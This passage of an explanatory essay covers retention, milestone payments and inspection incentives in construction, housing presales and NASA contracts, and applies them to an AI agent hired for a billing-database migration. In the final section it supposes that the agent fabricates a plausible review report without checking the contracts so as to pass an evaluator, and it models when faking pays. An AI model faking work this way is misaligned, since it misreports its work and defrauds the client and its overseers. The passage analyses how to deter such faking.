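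Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money still went missing. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly broken procedures, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt, which are rarely enough to convict anybody. The theft was hidden in false quantities of materials such as gravel, which someone would have to dig to check. The prices in the accounts were accurate, because anyone can look them up. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

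The auditors came from the usual government agency, which has a poor reputation, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. The auditors' findings still agreed fairly well with those of Olken's engineers. They also had to read their results aloud to the village, which may have made them harder to bribe and gave officials a reason to worry even without a prosecution. The audits had the largest effect where the village head would soon face re-election.

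Olken also tried using villagers as inspectors. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at the approval meetings by about 40 percent but made little difference to the missing money on average. They reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but had no effect on missing materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' monitoring worked only where no audit was coming. Where an audit was coming, villagers may have left the job to the auditors, in which case adding a second inspector can make the first one less careful.

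### Defects behind the wall

Even an honest and careful inspector can't see inside a finished wall. Construction contracts deal with this by limiting what acceptance settles. The exception in Sutcliffe's contract, for defects that a reasonable inspection would have missed, is common, but people can disagree about which inspection it refers to. isurv's *East Ham Court v Bernard Sunley* summarizes an earlier House of Lords case about a similar clause. The builder argued that the final certificate protected him because the architect had supervised the whole job, so a reasonable examination should have revealed the faults. The Lords rejected this because they took the clause to mean an examination at the end, when the finished work already hid the faults. Sutcliffe's contract was harsher on the client, because its exception also left out defects that an inspection during construction would have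 revealed.

Contracts usually add a defects period, during which the provider must repair faults at its own expense. Under AIA's general conditions, this period lasts one year from substantial completion. Final payment does not waive the client's claim for work that breaches the contract, though the conditions bar claims made more than ten years after completion. In England, a client generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, or twelve if the parties signed the contract as a deed.

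Such rights were no use to Sutcliffe against an insolvent builder, and his claim against the architects lasted from 1968 to 1974. The billing job could easily have defects of this kind. Testing one monthly billing run would not reveal an error in a discount that applies only when a customer renews for a second year, and the operator would have received its last $250 long before anyone noticed the error.

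### Who appoints, who pays and who checks

The Gujarat evidence concerns auditors paid by the factories they inspected, so it may not apply to every inspector paid by one side. A factory paying its own auditor wants a false pass, and nobody on the other side sees the work. In construction, the client pays the architect but loses if the architect passes bad work. Any bias is towards certifying too little, and the provider can challenge that in arbitration. An operator that chose and paid the evaluator of its own agent's work would be in the factory's position.

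Random assignment solves that problem, but someone must have the power to impose it. The regulator in Gujarat could order factories to accept an auditor they had not chosen. Two private parties would have to agree beforehand on an outside body to assign the inspector. Sutcliffe's contract provided for this kind of outside appointment in disputes. If the two sides could not agree on an arbitrator within 14 days, the president of the architects' institute appointed one.

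There is a stronger case for checking inspectors than for any particular way of paying them, since accuracy improved in Gujarat when checks became likely and when results began to affect pay. But the checks have to be frequent or the penalty large. Suppose an inspector can save $3,500 by skipping a test. If a client repeats one test in five, and a repeat always exposes the fraud, cheating pays unless getting caught costs the inspector more than $17,500. At the 4 percent rate of ordinary Indonesian audits, the penalty would have to exceed $87,500. A laboratory with a large business might lose that much, but a small one probably would not.

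Repeat checks also need something left to measure. The factories were still polluting ten days later, and engineers could dig up the roads. In the billing job, nobody could compare the records again unless the company kept its old database.

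## Why has money held back until completion caused so many disputes?

Retention is meant to cover defects that appear after the certifier has approved the work. In Britain, clients typically keep 3 to 5 percent of each payment, release half of the retained money when the building is ready to use, and hold the rest until the end of the defects period, often a year later. By then the provider has moved on to other jobs and may never work for that client again. A dispute over the remaining money can easily cost more than the amount withheld.

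The sum held back on each job is small, but the Construction Leadership Council, a joint body of industry and government, estimates that £4 billion to £6 billion of retention is outstanding in Britain at any time. Lord Leong, the minister responsible for a bill to ban the practice, gave that estimate to the House of Lords in June 2026, in a speech collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Leong contributions to the Commercial Payments Bill [HL] 2026-27*.

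### When a provider goes back, and when a client pays

Suppose an electrical firm wires an office block for £200,000. Its client is the main contractor, the company that has agreed to put up the whole building and hires subcontractors for parts of it. At 5 percent, the main contractor keeps £10,000. It pays half of that when the offices open and still holds £5,000 a year later, when some of the lights have stopped working. The electrical firm gains by returning to fix them if

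p × R + V > C

where R is the retained sum, p is the chance that the main contractor will actually pay it after the repair, V is the future profit the firm would lose by refusing, and C is what the repair costs the firm. If the firm is sure of being paid, p is 1, and the retained sum plus the value of its reputation only has to exceed the cost of the repair.

| Cost of repair | Future profit needed if payment is certain | Future profit needed if payment is a coin toss |
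|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | None | None |
| £4,000 | None | More than £1,500 |
| £8,000 | More than £3,000 | More than £5,500 |

So a client with a reputation for keeping retention will get fewer repairs. (The formula leaves out the risk that the client sues over the defect, which matters more for expensive repairs than for cheap ones.)

Now suppose the lights work perfectly and the main contractor still doesn't pay. The electrical firm could claim the £5,000 it is owed, with a 70 percent chance of winning, but it would spend £4,000 on advice and staff time that it can't recover. The claim is worth £3,500 on average, £500 less than it costs, so if the main contractor offers £1,000 to close the account, the firm should take it. With £50,000 at stake and the same costs, it should refuse that offer, so small subcontractors are the most exposed to nonpayment.

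The main contractor doesn't need to plan any of this. It can query a scratched panel, ask for another copy of a manual, or leave the invoice unanswered, and it keeps the use of the money for each month of delay. The British government's response to a public consultation, *Late payment consultation* (2026), reports that businesses affected by late payment spend an average of 86 hours a year chasing it. That figure covers all industries and all kinds of invoice.

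Providers can hold out too, usually before the building opens. Suppose the electrical firm has finished everything except the test certificate that the offices need to open, and each day of delay costs the main contractor £2,000. Another electrician would need two weeks to repeat the tests, so the delay alone would cost £28,000. The firm can therefore demand £15,000 for some disputed extra work, and it would be cheaper for the main contractor to pay and try to recover the money in court later. By refusing to finish, the firm risks its £10,000 of retention and any future work from this client. A larger retention would discourage the demand but also leave the main contractor with more money to hold back afterwards.

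For an AI agent, even the $500 of retention on the billing job might exceed the cost of a repair, because the operator can often rerun the agent cheaply. But the operator's reputation may be worth very little if it can reopen under another name. And $500 won't pay for many hours of a person's time to settle a dispute over whether the repair worked.

### When the company holding the money fails

A main contractor with forty subcontractors like the electrical firm would still hold £200,000 of their money a year after the building opened. It can usually spend that money on other jobs. Many respondents to the government's consultation thought this benefit to the payer was the real reason for retention.

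If the main contractor becomes insolvent, each subcontractor has to claim its £5,000 alongside the other creditors, even if its work was perfect and the building's owner had paid the main contractor in full.

Carillion, then Britain's second-largest construction company, went into liquidation in January 2018. A parliamentary inquiry found that it owed about £2 billion to some 30,000 suppliers, subcontractors and other short-term creditors. Retention was only part of that debt, but subcontractors could have done little to avoid that part. They had already done the work, so they could not limit what they were owed by stopping, as a supplier worried about a customer can.

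Carillion was unusually large, but main contractors fail every year. The Construction Leadership Council puts the retention lost to insolvency at about £223 million a year, roughly 4 to 6 percent of the money outstanding. At that rate, the electrical firm's expected loss from waiting a year for its £5,000 would be about £190 to £280. This is a rough estimate from a minister's speech in favour of a ban, and it leaves out money that solvent clients never paid.

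One remedy is to hold retention on trust. The client holds the money, but it belongs to the provider, subject to the client's right to use it for defects, so the client's other creditors can't take it. A widely used family of British building contracts already describes retention this way, but the wording alone doesn't protect the provider. In *MacJordan Construction v Brookmount Erostin*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1991, a developer had agreed to hold a builder's retention on trust but had never set any money aside. When the developer failed, there was no separate fund for the builder to own, and the developer's bank had first claim on what was left.

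A provider can ask a court to order the client to set the money aside, but only while the client is still solvent, which usually means suing the client in the middle of a job. New Zealand relieved providers of that burden by making retention trusts compulsory on commercial building contracts from 2017. At first, clients could mix the trust money with their own. Since October 2023 they have had to keep it in a separate bank account or cover it with a guarantee.

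A trust protects the provider if the client becomes insolvent, but a solvent client can still refuse to release the money by insisting that a repair is unfinished.

Subcontractors can also go unpaid when the building's owner becomes insolvent. Main contractors used to protect themselves with pay-when-paid clauses, under which a subcontractor received nothing until the main contractor had been paid. The subcontractor therefore carried the risk that a company it had no contract with would refuse to pay or run out of money. Britain's Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 (the Construction Act) made these clauses ineffective unless the company above the main contractor is insolvent, which is when the subcontractor most needs to be paid.

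Main contractors could get around that rule by linking payment to a certificate instead of to their own receipt of money. A firm that dug the foundations might have to wait years for its retention, until an architect certified that the whole building was free of defects. Since 2011 the Act has also barred terms that make payment depend on whether somebody has performed a different contract. A subcontract can still set a distant date for releasing retention, as long as the date doesn't depend on anyone else's work.

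### Payment notices and the rule on silence

The Construction Act grew out of a 1994 report by Sir Michael Latham, which the government and the industry had commissioned to find out why building work produced so many disputes. The Act limited pay-when-paid clauses, gave providers the right to stop work if they weren't paid, set deadlines for objecting to a bill, and created a fast way to settle disputes.

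Suppose the electrical firm applies for £120,000 partway through the job, when its work is really worth £80,000, and the payment falls due on 1 June. If the contract sets no dates of its own, the timetable runs as follows:

1. By 6 June, the main contractor must send a payment notice stating how much it thinks it owes and how it worked that out.
2. By 11 June, it may send a "pay less" notice if it wants to pay less than the sum already notified. This notice must also give a figure and the reasoning behind it.
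3. By 18 June, it must pay.

If the main contractor sends neither notice, it owes the full £120,000, because the firm's own application sets the sum. (If the contract doesn't require applications, the provider can send a notice once the payer has missed the deadline, and the date for payment is postponed to allow for the delay.) But under the American Institute of Architects' conditions, the money stays with the client if no one responds. Some escrow programs for AI agents go further and refund the client if nobody decides in time.

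If the main contractor still doesn't pay, the electrical firm can go to adjudication. An adjudicator, usually a lawyer, surveyor or engineer, should be in place within seven days and must normally decide within another 28. The loser has to comply straight away, even if it plans to take the dispute to a court or arbitrator later. When the claim rests on a missed notice, the adjudicator only has to check the dates, not value the wiring.

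People in the industry call this a "smash and grab" adjudication, and payers complain that it rewards inflated claims. In this example, the electrical firm receives £40,000 that it hasn't earned because the main contractor missed a deadline. A firm that inflated every application would lose little when the main contractor replied on time, and would occasionally win a large payment.

For a while, the courts made the rule even harsher. In *ISG v Seevic College* (2014), a judge held that a college that missed its deadlines had in effect agreed to the builder's valuation for that payment, so it could not ask another adjudicator to value the same work. The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in *S&T v Grove* (2018). The payer may now ask for a proper valuation, but only after paying the sum it failed to challenge.

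Overpayments during a job are also fairly easy to correct, because each application uses running totals. If the electrical firm does another £50,000 of work the following month, the true total is £130,000, and the main contractor owes only £10,000 more. The main danger is an inflated claim near the end of the job, or from a firm about to fail, because there may be no later payment to adjust and nobody to repay the excess.

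On balance, the rule seems reasonable for construction. The payer can avoid it by sending a short notice with its own figure, and before the Act a provider could wait months to learn why it hadn't been paid. But the rule depends on the payer being able to judge the work within a few days. If faults take longer to find, the payer would have to guess at a low figure every time to protect itself, and providers would dispute those guesses.

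Researchers at King's College London and the Adjudication Society counted 2,264 referrals to adjudication in the year to April 2024, then a record. That total covers every kind of construction dispute and doesn't measure how many firms with £5,000 at stake decided a claim wasn't worth bringing. Adjudication is quick, but each side generally pays its own costs even if it wins, so it doesn't much change whether the electrical firm's claim is worth bringing.

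### The proposed ban

The British government asked for views on retention between 31 July and 23 October 2025, as part of a wider consultation on late payment. The two options were to ban retention in construction contracts or to allow it only if clients protected the money, either in a separate bank account or with a guarantee from an insurer or surety.

Of the 867 responses to the whole consultation, 238 came from the construction sector. Among those who commented on retention, 87 percent wanted reform, and about half of these could accept either a ban on retention or protection of the money. Sixty-two percent of respondents said a ban would stop abuse, and 65 percent said protection would. These figures reflect the opinions of people who chose to reply. Three-quarters of the businesses that gave their size had fewer than 50 staff, and firms of that size are more likely to be waiting for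 retention than holding it.

In its response of 24 March 2026, the government proposed a ban, which it considered simpler to implement and easier to enforce than protection. Its economic analysis also found that a ban would cost the industry and its clients less. The government promised to consult further before taking a final decision, but eight weeks later it introduced the Commercial Payments Bill, which included the ban.

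*Commercial Payments Bill and its impact on construction contracts* (2026), an analysis of the July version by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, explains how the ban would take effect. For the first two years, companies could still agree new retention clauses. In the third year, they could hold money only under existing clauses. At the end of that year, all remaining clauses would lapse and the money would fall due within 30 days. Public bodies would then have a further 30 days to pay it, and private companies a further 60.

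A client that still withheld retention after that would owe the retention, interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, and a fixed penalty of £40 or half the withheld sum, whichever was higher. The electrical firm would then have reason to claim, because a 70 percent chance of winning its £5,000 plus a £2,500 penalty would be worth £5,250 before interest, against costs of £4,000. But a firm owed only £1,500 would still lose money by claiming.

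The bill would also require the payer to send a pay less notice at least seven days before the final date for payment. Contracts can currently set their own deadline. The bill would limit how far a provider's late notice can push back the payment date, but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out that if the provider sends its notice near that limit, the payer may have no time left to object. The payer would then presumably owe the full claim.

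For business contracts in general, the government had considered a rule much closer to the one in construction. A client that hadn't disputed an invoice within 30 days would have had to pay it in full and on time. Some respondents thought 30 days was too generous, while others said real problems could take longer to find. Under the bill, a client that disputes an invoice late, or without giving enough information, would owe the supplier a fixed sum but could still dispute the invoice.

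Trade bodies for subcontractors have campaigned for the ban. FIS (2026), which represents companies that fit out building interiors, said it briefed members of the House of Lords and met the small business minister within ten days in June. Some peers wanted to keep retention in a limited form, according to Burges Salmon's *Government shows no sign of backing down on retentions ban*, but the government made no exceptions. BCIS's *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026) reports that the Lords debated more than 100 amendments in committee and left the main construction provisions unchanged.

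The bill completed its report stage in the Lords on 15 September 2026 and was due for its third reading there on 20 October, according to *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights* (Salvador, 2026). It then has to pass the House of Commons. In July, the Small Business Commissioner, who would enforce many of the new rules, hoped it would become law by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (*A Bill progresses at pace through Parliament*, 2026). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thought it unlikely to reach the Commons before early 2027. On either timetable, retention is still lawful in December 2026, and companies can agree new retention clauses for at least two more years.

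### What clients would lose

Supporters of retention argue that it is cheap and gives providers a reason to finish the last few jobs and come back for repairs. The client needs no surety, bank or lawsuit. Retention also helps clients with little other influence over a builder. Lord Bourne, who chairs a charity that provides student residences, told the Lords that the law on retention affects institutions like his. A charity that builds one residence in a decade can't offer the builder much future work, so V in the formula is small and the retained money has to be most of the builder's incentive.

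Critics reply that the money withheld rarely, if ever, covers the cost of defects or of a provider's insolvency. That is a good objection to retention as compensation. In the $1,000,000 building, the retention covered only an eighth of the overrun. But retention can work as an incentive even when it is smaller than another company's repair bill, because it only has to make returning worthwhile for the original provider. That provider knows where the cables run and might fix for £2,000 what another company would charge £6,000 to investigate and repair.

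It is harder to say whether retention improves buildings. Respondents to the consultation complained that defects are still too common, even though retention is routine. That shows retention isn't enough, but there might be even more defects without it. Answering the question would require comparing similar jobs with and without retention, as Giuffrida and Rovigatti did for bonds. If the bill passes, companies would lose the right to agree new retention clauses at the start of the third year, and researchers could compare contracts signed shortly before and after that date.

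The government accepts that clients would need other kinds of security and has promised to help develop a larger market for surety bonds. Bonds would cost more than retention, and the weakest firms might be unable to get them. Clients would also want bonds that pay on demand, which sureties may refuse to offer. Law360's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* reports lawyers' warnings that developers may struggle to get the same protection from bonds or letters of credit.

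Project bank accounts pay subcontractors directly from a shared account. This gets money to them sooner and protects it if the main contractor fails, but it leaves the client with nothing to hold back if the work is defective. A trust account would keep some money available for repairs, though it isn't clear that the bill would allow one.

Clients would probably also check work more strictly before each payment, since they would have less money in hand afterwards. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects this, and expects clients to deduct compensation for delay as soon as it arises, whereas many now settle it against the retention at the end. The firm predicts more adjudications as a result, at least until the courts have explained what the new rules allow, so a ban meant to reduce disputes about the end of a job could cause more during it.

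The cheapest substitute is to rearrange the price. Instead of deducting 5 percent from each payment, the main contractor could agree to pay the electrical firm £195,000 for the wiring and £5,000 once it has repaired any defects found in the first year. The main contractor would hold the same £5,000 at the end of that year as it does now, but would call it a final milestone. The bill defines retention to include holding back a percentage of the contract's total until some condition is met, which could easily cover this arrangement. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thinks such a milestone is probably lawful if the provider receives every earlier payment in full, but expects companies to dispute it in adjudication and in court. If the main contractor lost, it would owe the electrical firm a £2,500 penalty as well as the £5,000.

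## What happens when payment is tied to milestones?

If the main contractor turned the electrical firm's retention into a final milestone, the two companies would have to agree on what earns the last £5,000. It could be an inspection at the end of the first year, or lights that still work by then. If they chose the inspection, the firm could collect its money even if half the lights had stopped working.

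### What each payment is for

For each milestone, the client and the provider agree on an event, a way to check that it has happened, a date and a price. The choice of event matters most, because a payment can reward activity, a finished part or a working result.

In the billing job, the company could pay for activity, such as two weeks of work on the field map or a meeting to review it. Activity is easy to check, and the operator gets paid even if the old database turns out too disordered to move. This arrangement suits research, where neither side knows whether the job is possible. But the company could pay for several stages and still have nothing it can use.

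A finished part, such as the complete field map, is worth more to the company because another provider could take it over. Parts can still pass their own tests but fail together. For example, the trial move might work on a copy made in March, but the live move might fail in May because staff had added a new type of discount in between.

The monthly billing run is a working result. If the company paid the whole $10,000 only after that run succeeded, it would lose none of the fee to a failed agent. But the operator would have to finance all the work and carry risks it can't control, such as errors already in the old records. It would either charge for those risks or turn the job down, and a small operator might not be able to wait for the money.

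### Front-loading

A payment schedule is front-loaded if it pays more for the early milestones than they cost and leaves too little to cover the later ones. Providers have honest reasons to ask for this, because they need cash to start and early payment reduces what they lose if the client stops paying.

Suppose the billing job costs the operator $8,000, with most of the difficult work at the end. Leaving retention aside, the company could divide its $10,000 in several ways:

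| Stage | Operator's cost | Front-loaded | Equal payments | In proportion to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field map | $500 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $625 |
| Trial move | $1,500 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $1,875 |
| Live move | $2,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $3,125 |
| Billing run | $3,500 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $4,375 |
| **Operator's gain from finishing, once the trial move is paid for** | | **−$3,000** | **−$1,000** | **+$1,500** |

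Under the front-loaded schedule, the operator has received $7,000 after the trial move and would have to spend another $6,000 to collect the last $3,000. Only its reputation or the threat of a lawsuit would keep it on the job. The company has $3,000 left to pay a replacement that might charge $7,500.

Equal payments reduce what the operator here loses by leaving before the job is done, even though they look neutral. A client can easily miss this because it rarely knows the operator's costs. At each stage, it could instead ask what another firm would charge to finish the job, and try to keep at least that much unpaid. The imbalance between early and late costs may be worse with an AI agent than in building work, because a model can probably draft a field map in minutes, while people may need days to trace every discrepancy in the final totals.

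### Homes sold before they exist

The largest test of staged payment is in housing. Developers in India and China commonly sell flats before building them and use the buyers' money to pay for construction. If a developer fails, buyers may have paid for homes that nobody will finish, so both countries require developers to keep some of the money in a controlled account.

India's Real Estate (Regulation and Development) Act of 2016 (RERA) requires a developer to put 70 percent of what buyers pay into a separate account for the project they are buying into. The developer may withdraw money only in proportion to the work completed, and an architect, an engineer and an accountant must certify that proportion. According to TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, every withdrawal requires an accountant's certificate, and a yearly audit must confirm that the money went into the right project.

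The developer is free to spend the other 30 percent. According to guidance from WIRC of ICAI (2023), a regional council of India's institute of chartered accountants, the auditor need not verify how the developer used it. Suppose the flats in a project sell for 100 million rupees, and the land and construction cost 85 million. Even after every buyer has paid in full, the account has received only 70 million. If the developer has spent the other 30 million on land for another project, it must find the missing 15 million elsewhere or stop building. The developer can also draw on the account to cover the cost of the land, so some of the money may be gone before much is built.

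Fewer projects seem to stall now. ICRA's *Regulatory reforms drive gradual easing of stalled inventory* (2026), a report from an Indian credit-rating agency, credits the Act with a sharp decline in newly stalled projects since 2018. But it also gives some credit to a new insolvency law and stricter tax compliance, both introduced in roughly the same period, and to the industry's consolidation after the pandemic, so the decline doesn't show how much the accounts achieved.

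Enforcement has a much worse reputation. In February 2026, the chief justice and another judge of India's Supreme Court said it would be better to abolish the state regulators that enforce the Act because they help only builders, according to Roy's *Better to abolish RERA, it only helps builders*. The case was about moving one regulator's office, and the remark was not a finding about the accounts. *Time to perform or perish*, a commentary in The Pioneer, describes builders who used proxies to get approvals and diverted funds, and others who ignored a ban on sales at 189 delayed projects in Pune. Buyers and others had filed 189,000 complaints nationwide, and regulators had resolved 155,000 of them, though resolving a complaint doesn't necessarily mean the home was finished.

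According to a government answer published by the Parliament of India, if a project's registration lapses, the regulator can arrange for a public body or the buyers' own association to finish the building. This resembles a surety's option to bring in a replacement contractor, but there is no surety to pay for the work. The buyers have only the money left in the account and what they can still raise.

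In India, weak supervision seems to have caused more of the harm than the gap in the rule did. It is harder to tell whether the certificates were accurate. Developers normally hire the professionals who certify their withdrawals, as the factories in Gujarat hired their auditors.

### China's supervised accounts

Since 1994, Chinese law has required developers to spend presale money on the project the buyers paid for. Local governments wrote the detailed rules. Typically, a city's housing bureau estimated how much the building would cost to finish, and the developer had to keep that amount in a supervised bank account. The bank released it in stages, for example when the structure reached its full height and when the building passed its final inspection. Developers could usually withdraw anything above the estimate.

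Chinese buyers were more exposed than most clients because they generally paid the full price long before they could move in. They made a down payment, a bank lent them the rest and paid it to the developer, and their monthly repayments began. Unlike the client of the $1,000,000 building, a Chinese buyer with a mortgage had no unpaid balance to withhold from the developer, and so depended on the account. Indian buyers often pay in instalments as the building rises, so they can withhold at least some of the price.

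Large developers moved presale money around their groups to buy land and repay debts. This worked while sales were growing. When credit tightened and sales fell in 2021, Evergrande and several other developers ran out of cash, and work stopped at sites across the country. On 30 June 2022, buyers at an Evergrande project in Jingdezhen announced they would stop paying their mortgages unless construction resumed. Within weeks, buyers at more than 300 projects had made similar threats. They were withholding money from their banks because they no longer owed the developers anything.

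Some buyers argued that the banks deserved it, accusing them of paying out loans before construction reached the stage that lending rules required, or of sending the money to the developer's ordinary accounts.

In China, the clearest failure was in supervision. The certificates probably mattered less, because anyone can see whether a tower has reached its full height, and developers needed no certificate to spend money that had never entered an account. The withdrawal rule also contributed. Developers could take out more when the estimated cost to finish was low, and the local governments that set the estimates earned much of their income by selling land to the same developers.

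As Evergrande's problems became public, some cities restricted withdrawals to keep the remaining money for construction. This made it harder for developers already short of cash to pay their builders. In November 2022, national regulators let sounder developers replace up to 30 percent of the locked money with a bank guarantee. This freed cash, but buyers then depended on the bank to honor its guarantee for that share.

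### NASA buys a delivery service

A client has a much easier time if it can state the result in advance. NASA could do this when it was about to retire the Space Shuttle and needed someone else to carry cargo to the International Space Station, because a capsule either arrives with its cargo or doesn't.

In 2006, NASA agreed to pay two companies fixed sums for reaching set milestones. SpaceX, then a small rocket company, could earn up to $278 million, and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves and pay for any overruns.

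Each company proposed its own milestones and negotiated them with NASA. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the programme, reproduces a paper by the programme's manager, Alan Lindenmoyer, on how they worked. The milestones came at least once a quarter, and each had a planned date and objective criteria for success. NASA specified what the vehicles had to do and the station's safety rules, but left the design to the companies. By April 2010, it had made more than 70 changes to its requirements for connecting with the station without paying extra.

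GAO's *NASA* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, lists the price of each of SpaceX's 22 milestones. Grouped by what they rewarded, they look like this:

| What NASA paid for | Number of milestones | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and design reviews | 9 | $176 million |
| Raising private money | 3 | $30 million |
| Engine tests and a communications unit | 3 | $37 million |
| Readiness reviews and a test of cargo integration | 4 | $20 million |
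| Demonstration flights | 3 | $15 million |

Most of the money therefore rewarded activity. By June 2009, SpaceX had collected $234 million, or 84 percent of the total, without flying any of its demonstration missions. It would earn only $5 million for each of those flights, which was far too little incentive to finish a rocket.

SpaceX had better reasons to finish. In December 2008, NASA had awarded it a separate contract, worth about $1.6 billion, for 12 cargo deliveries. By the end of the programme, SpaceX had also put in $454 million of its own money, against $396 million from the government. NASA paid early, but probably no more than the work was costing, so SpaceX couldn't have profited by walking away.

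### Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler passed its first two technical reviews on schedule, but its reusable rocket needed hundreds of millions of dollars more than NASA was offering. The original schedule had several financing milestones, but the company's bankers persuaded it to raise everything at once. NASA agreed to combine the later rounds into a single milestone of $500 million, due in May 2007. By July, after an extension, the company had raised $300 million. NASA gave notice in September and ended the agreement in October.

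NASA had paid $32.1 million for three completed milestones, and within about four months it had committed $170 million of the unspent money to a replacement, Orbital Sciences. A financing milestone partly replaces a surety's credit check, because it tests whether the provider can afford to finish the work, and does so before the client has paid much. But NASA got almost nothing for its $32.1 million. It kept the right to use the company's design documents but, according to Hackler, never did. In 2011, a buyer paid $25,000 for the company's remaining assets at auction.

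The company blamed NASA for refusing to promise it a delivery contract, without which investors couldn't count on even one customer. It was also looking for money just as the American mortgage crisis began. Lindenmoyer took the complaint seriously and concluded that NASA shouldn't expect companies to raise money from investors unless it was willing to commit to buying their services. A provider's ability to meet a fundraising milestone may therefore depend on the client's commitment as well as the provider's own finances.

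### Delays and extra payments

SpaceX flew its first demonstration in December 2010, 18 months late. Its capsule reached the station in May 2012, nearly three years late. That flight met all the remaining objectives, so NASA dropped the third demonstration.

NASA didn't owe SpaceX anything for the cost of these delays, but it paid more anyway. By 2011 the Shuttle was about to retire, and NASA had few other ways to supply the station. *Commercial Launch Vehicles* (Chaplain 2011), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that NASA added milestones worth $236 million, split equally between SpaceX and Orbital. The money went mainly to more testing, including some tests that NASA would normally require on any spacecraft.

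The companies hadn't asked for the money, so this wasn't a holdout, but it had a similar cause. Chaplain warned that a client with a critical need may have to pay more to get what it wants on time, and a fixed price doesn't remove that risk.

The programme still looks like a good deal. Hackler reports that SpaceX's rocket cost about $400 million to develop, compared with a government cost model's estimate of between $443 million and about $4 billion for developing it in NASA's usual way. Those figures imply a saving of about 10 to 90 percent.

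### What the audits found

GAO approved of how NASA ran the development programme. It found that 95 percent of the funding had gone to milestone payments, and that NASA made each payment only after checking that the company had met the milestone.

Auditors were less satisfied with one of the delivery contracts that followed. *Commercial Cargo* (2013), a report by NASA's inspector general, examined Orbital's contract for eight deliveries at about $1.9 billion. Each delivery had ten milestones. The first seven, worth 70 percent of the price, covered building the rocket and capsule, and only the last three depended on preparing, launching and delivering the cargo.

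NASA kept paying for parts while the launch dates slipped. By May 2013, it had paid 70 percent of the price of three deliveries, 50 percent of a fourth and 40 percent of a fifth, although Orbital had not yet flown to the International Space Station. Work on the first six deliveries had started an average of 41 months before their planned launches, compared with the standard 24 to 30. If the demonstration flight had revealed a serious design fault, NASA would already have paid for work on several missions with the same fault. The inspector general questioned roughly $150 million of these payments.

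NASA replied that the risk of an undersupplied station outweighed the financial risk. Orbital pointed out that it would have to pay for any redesign itself. NASA had also started to change the payment schedule by making the sixth delivery payment depend on a successful test flight of the rocket. The inspector general wanted that payment to wait for the full demonstration, which would also test whether the capsule could reach the station.

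Orbital's demonstration succeeded in September 2013. The rocket carrying its third delivery exploded seconds after launch in October 2014. NASA had already paid at least 70 percent of the price of that delivery.

NASA has had the same difficulty with its programme for carrying astronauts. It awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract in 2014, and Boeing's capsule, Starliner, probably won't be certified to carry crews before 2027. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised flights too early, when they might never take place. The inspector general concluded that NASA had accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules partly because of the company's long experience in space.

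## Does paying on inspection still work when quality is hard to specify?

Few clients can state the result they want as simply as NASA could. Suppose the company with the new billing database asks an operator to review 200 unusual customer discounts and report which ones the database applies wrongly. A proper review costs the operator $300, mostly to pay a person to read old contracts alongside the agent. The agent could instead write a plausible report for almost nothing, without opening the contracts. An evaluator will look at the report before the company pays, but can't repeat all 200 checks.

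### How large the fee has to be

Let w be the fee and c the cost of doing the work properly. A good report passes inspection with probability g, and a poor one with probability b. An operator that does the work earns wg − c on average, and one that fakes it earns wb. The honest choice pays at least as well if

w(g − b) ≥ c

If the work costs $300 (c) and inspection passes 90 percent of good reports (g) and 30 percent of poor ones (b), a $500 fee is enough to make doing the work worthwhile. If inspection passes 80 percent of poor reports, the fee has to be $3,000.

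| Chance that a poor report passes | Smallest fee that makes honest work pay | Average payment for honest work | Average profit on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $500 | $450 | $150 |
| 0.6 | $1,000 | $900 | $600 |
| 0.8 | $3,000 | $2,700 | $2,400 |
| 0.9 | No fee is enough | – | – |

In the last row, the evaluator can't tell good reports from poor ones, so paying on its approval gives the agent no incentive to write a good one. If a tidy fabricated report passes more often than an honest one full of awkward findings, raising the fee makes faking more attractive.

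Moving from the third row to the first would save the company $2,250 on each honest report, so it could spend up to that much on a better evaluator without losing money. But a company that doesn't know b will probably offer around $500 and get faked reports.

Collateral is another way to raise the stakes. If the operator also forfeits K when its report fails, the condition becomes

(w + K)(g − b) ≥ c

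With b at 0.8, a $500 fee and $2,500 of collateral would satisfy the condition. But an honest operator still fails one inspection in ten and loses its collateral each time. On average, it would earn $450 in fees, lose $250 in collateral and spend $300 on the work, for a net loss of $100 per job, so it should turn the job down. With a $600 fee and $2,400 of collateral, it would break even.

Breaking even on average may not reassure a small operator. Over ten jobs, one failure leaves it level and two leave it $3,000 down, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. If the company receives the forfeited collateral, it also has a new incentive to get a good report rejected, because it would gain $3,000, including the fee it saves. On-demand bonds have a similar problem.

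### Work that the test leaves out

The condition above treats effort as a single quantity. In practice, an operator decides both how much effort to make and where to direct it, and a fee that depends on a test encourages the operator to focus on whatever the test covers.

Commercial building contracts commonly reward or penalise the builder according to the completion date. Home remodelling contracts rarely do, although delays are frequent and miserable for the people living in the house. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attribute the difference to how well clients can judge quality. Commercial clients can specify and monitor it because their buildings are more standardised, while a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

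In their model, the builder divides its attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. For a flat payment, the builder is content to do a normal amount of work and will divide its attention however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, even a small one, makes the builder put all its attention into speed, and the job is worthless without some care. A penalty for speed makes the builder neglect the schedule and do less work overall. So the homeowner does best with a flat payment, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

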